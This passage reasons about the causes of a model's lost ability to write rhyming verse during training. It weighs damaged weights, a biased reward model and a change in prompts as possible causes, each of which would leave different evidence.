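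The loss could also have had more than one cause. If restarting restored half of the lost ability and a better reward model restored the rest, damaged weights and biased selection would each account for part of the loss. If a change in the prompts contributed, the training set would contain fewer poems of every kind, but the rhyming share would be the same among winners and samples, and accuracy on verse would be normal.
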